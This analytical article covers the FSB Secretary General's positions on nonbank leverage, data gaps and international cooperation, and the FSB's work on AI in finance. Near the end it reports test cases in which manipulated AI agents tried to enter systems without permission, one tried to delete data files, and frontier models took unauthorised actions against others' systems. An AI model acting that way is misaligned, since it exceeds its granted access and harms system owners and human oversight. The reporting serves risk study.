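- In early 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors rushed to withdraw from some investment funds and money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let people take their money out daily. The funds sold assets to pay them, which added to the stress in the markets. Investors who had borrowed to trade also faced margin calls, which are demands for more cash to cover possible losses.
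- In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed. The banks that had dealt with it sold the shares behind its bets, and several lost heavily.
- After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commodity prices swung so widely that margin calls left some traders short of cash.
- In September 2022 yields on British government bonds, known as gilts, jumped, so their prices fell. Funds that pension schemes used to match their future payments suddenly needed cash. Some could not raise it from the schemes in time and sold gilts instead, which drove yields higher still. The Bank of England had to step in.

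Schindler argued that the older rules for nonbanks did not address this kind of danger, because they were mainly meant to protect investors and keep markets honest. A fund can treat its investors fairly and tell them everything they need to know, but still do damage by selling into a falling market at the same time as others.

The four episodes show that nonbanks can amplify a shock, but not how often this happens or how much trouble nonbanks prevent by spreading risk beyond the banks. Schindler accepted that nonbanks spread risk and can keep lending when banks pull back.

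### What he wants on data and leverage

His main request in Budapest was for better data, and he described three problems. Some countries have no law that makes nonbanks report what regulators need. Where data exist, authorities may have collected them for another purpose, such as protecting investors, so the data may not show how much a fund has borrowed. Some authorities have useful data but cannot share them because of legal or practical barriers. As a result, regulators often discover a weakness only when a crisis exposes it.

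He also wanted regulators to stop treating nonbanks as one group. The term covers pension funds, insurers, hedge funds, commodity traders and FinTech firms, which have little in common. In New York he admitted that loose language had hindered the FSB's work. When the FSB began studying leverage, which means investing with borrowed money, money market funds and some insurers and pension funds feared it was grouping them with heavily indebted hedge funds. A later FSB task force on nonbank data started with leveraged trading in government bonds, then narrowed its work to hedge funds.

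The repo market was one source of leverage that worried him. In a repo, a fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back soon, which amounts to a short-term loan secured by the bond. The lender usually advances a little less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 2 percent, a fund needs $2 million of its own money to hold $100 million of bonds, and a 2 percent fall in their price wipes out its stake. Schindler pointed out that some repos have no haircut, and that lenders can withdraw the money quickly.

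The FSB proposed recommendations on nonbank leverage in December 2024, and Schindler introduced them at a media briefing. When the FSB published the final version in July 2025, its Chair described the recommendations at the launch as part of a programme that began after the turmoil of 2020 (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair’s speech at the launch event for the FSB’s final report*, 2025). The programme aimed to reduce sudden surges in demand for cash, make the supply of cash more dependable under stress, and improve monitoring.

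Schindler has not presented this work as sufficient. "Do we have the tools if private credit were to suffer a shock", he asked in a January 2026 interview reported in *Regulators could struggle to cope with non-bank shock, FSB's top official warns* (Gerace and Roux, 2026). Private credit is lending to companies by funds instead of banks. He said the first step was for countries to implement the FSB's existing recommendations, where the Quarles review had found them lagging.

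### Should nonbanks face the same rules as banks?

His answer in New York was "both yes and no". Some nonbanks have the same weaknesses as banks and may need similar rules on capital or liquidity. Central banks have also had to rescue markets after trouble at nonbanks, and some countries have set up or are considering central bank lending facilities for nonbanks. Schindler thought this strengthened the case for bank-like rules, at least for some firms. But most nonbanks, unlike banks, don't take deposits that customers can withdraw in full at any time, so he thought it would be a mistake to copy the banking rules across the whole sector.

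He then answered what he called three misconceptions that he kept hearing in FSB consultations. One was that regulators wanted strict rules because they did not understand how useful nonbanks are. He replied that their usefulness was the reason for the rules, since the economy suffers when an important source of credit fails. Another was that regulators considered all nonbanks dangerous. He said they did not, and that each country could adapt the leverage recommendations to its own market.

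Schindler answered the last claim, that only banks need such rules because only banks have depositors, by pointing to money market funds. These offer daily withdrawals and a stable value, much as a bank account does. If many investors withdraw at once, the damage can spread well beyond them. He considered open-ended funds less like deposits than money market funds are, and private credit and hedge funds less like deposits still.

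This works well for money market funds but less well for hedge funds, where his case depends on their borrowing and their role in important markets.

His reply on the drawbacks of regulation is weaker. Some respondents had told the FSB that broad limits on leverage could push money out of regulated funds and into riskier channels with less oversight. Schindler said such points were valid but had to be weighed against the risk to the system, and he gave no estimate of either. His own Budapest speech supports the respondents' concern, because he said there that stricter bank rules had pushed business towards nonbanks, and a similar shift can happen again. That is a reason to apply the same rules to an activity wherever it takes place, which he did mention, but also to estimate the drawbacks before regulating. He ended by inviting researchers to test the claims made about nonbank regulation,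 which suggests he did not think the evidence had settled them.

A Risk.net article, *FSB chief defends global non-bank regulation drive*, announced that he "slams" a misconception. The speech itself was milder.

Some of the resistance comes from officials, including Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, an FSB member. In *Remarks At The US Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting*, Atkins (2026) restated his long-standing scepticism about designating nonbanks, a step by which the Council can put an individual firm under Federal Reserve supervision. Designation is a US power and separate from the FSB's recommendations, but his view shows how hard it may be for the FSB, which decides by consensus, to agree on tougher treatment of nonbanks.

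### Is international cooperation failing?

In his July 2026 speech, Schindler addressed the claim that multilateralism is dead. He noted that people who make it point to countries leaving international organisations, strains in the trading system and the breakdown of old security arrangements. He also cited Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former FSB Chair, who had spoken of a "rupture in the world order". Schindler called these developments "real and consequential" but thought it an exaggeration to extend them to every institution.

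Schindler thought the FSB had experienced "a change in consensus" rather than a collapse of cooperation. Members still wanted financial stability, even if they now chose different ways of reaching it. He said the FSB was as busy as ever, citing the AI consultation and the 29 payment plans.

The FSB's activity is weak evidence that cooperation is holding up, though, because the payment plans and AI practices are voluntary. Governments that don't want to be bound can easily agree to them, so members could keep producing such documents while agreeing less on important matters. Schindler set a harder test when he said that success would include "implementation that is consistent and credible". The interim findings of the Quarles review suggest that the FSB was not meeting it in 2025. This doesn't prove that cooperation is getting worse, since countries can be slow to implement rules for purely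 domestic reasons, but it makes his phrase "open for business" seem a little generous.

He also had a reason to sound confident. He warned that if members believed the talk of decline, they might stop taking part and so cause the decline. He may be right, but outsiders can therefore learn less from his public optimism.

### The FSB's work on AI

AI is part of Schindler's work on digital innovation. In July 2026 he said it "has the potential to transform financial services globally" by driving innovation, efficiency and better risk management. He also said its adoption raised cross-border problems, naming transparency, accountability, resilience and the secure use of data, and that the members had made AI a priority. His remarks were much more general than the 2017 paper that his Financial Innovation Network drafted, and he did not mention frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

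Martin Moloney, Schindler's deputy, gave a longer FSB speech on technology, *Mind the speed* (2025), although its page describes the speaker as Secretary General. Moloney discussed similar topics in another talk, *Keynote by Martin Moloney, Deputy Secretary General, FSB*.

Other people have presented most of the FSB's recent AI work, and Schindler's personal contribution is not known. In October 2025 the FSB delivered a report to the G20 on how to monitor financial firms' use of AI and the weaknesses that could result. Bailey introduced it in his letter that month.

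In April 2026 the FSB gathered information on Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. Schindler's part in this is also unknown. Two months later the FSB opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms. In *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, the law firm Linklaters linked the timing to growing concern about AI and cybersecurity, partly caused by the announcement of Mythos.

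Michelle Bowman, chair of the FSB's supervision and regulation committee, gave the opening remarks on the consultation. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the group that worked on it. She said the practices should help firms adopt AI responsibly while the technology changes quickly, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). Schindler's only known public role in the consultation was describing it in his July speech.

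### What the 12 practices ask of firms

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), said that firms seemed to be adopting AI faster than in 2024. Banks used it widely to detect fraud and assess credit risk, but were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions that affect customers. The FSB also saw a risk in not adopting AI, since a firm without it may struggle to catch fraud.

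Four of the practices are about how a firm is run. Its board should make sure that the use of AI fits the firm's strategy and appetite for risk, someone should be clearly accountable, AI should be part of the firm's ordinary risk management, and the firm should keep its skills and rules up to date. The other eight apply to particular uses of AI:

- assess how important and how risky each use is, before and after it starts
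- choose a model that suits the task and its risks
- keep the data accurate, complete and secure
- understand how the system reaches its results, and add other controls where that is not possible
- test and monitor its performance
- match human oversight to the risk and to how independently the system acts
- prepare for AI-related cyberattacks
- manage the dependence on outside suppliers

The FSB called these practices a menu and said it was not setting an international standard. They do not replace national law. Large firms that use AI in critical functions may need stronger versions, while a small firm may need only some of them.

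The GFMA (2026), a global association of financial market firms, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of benefits and risks, but asked it to keep the practices and case studies from becoming prescriptive requirements. Similarly, Bowman argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

The final version came out on 15 October 2026. It has more on documentation, transparency, suppliers and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval,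 according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

The practices are sensible advice for a single firm, but they do less about the dangers to the whole financial system that Schindler's network described in 2017. A bank can arrange a second AI supplier in case the first fails, but this protects it much less than it thinks if both suppliers use the same underlying model or every other bank has the same backup. Only someone who can see across many firms can spot this, so the FSB's separate monitoring work matters at least as much as the practices.

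### Bailey's warnings about frontier AI

The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, though it thought some of them would help. Bailey warned about those risks in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026. Schindler's part in the letter is not known.

Bailey wrote that frontier models were becoming more autonomous, better at solving problems, and more capable as threats. His most immediate concern was cyber risk, according to a Financial Stability Board press release (2026). He asked governments to prioritize support for the safe release and deployment of models. He also asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack and that their critical technology suppliers could withstand one.

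He wanted firms and suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Martin added that the warning followed cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems.

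The request to governments went further than the FSB's earlier advice to firms. Bailey said many jurisdictions had no effective procedures for managing how companies develop and release frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. Bank regulators cannot fix this alone, because they oversee the firms that use the models but generally not the companies that build them. Finance ministries are better placed because they can press other parts of their governments to act. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

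Bailey also saw a danger in investors' enthusiasm for AI. They had borrowed more to buy shares while prices were high and a few companies made up much of the market. He thought this could worsen a fall in AI-related shares, through much the same forced selling that Schindler had described in his speeches on nonbanks.

Bailey's next letter, on 12 October, again listed AI among the main risks, alongside volatile government bond markets and private credit. It introduced the final version of the 12 practices and several other reports, including one on stablecoins and a consultation on modernising regulation. The press release, which Basar (2026) reprinted in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, said that safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027, but it announced no new measures on the release of frontier models.
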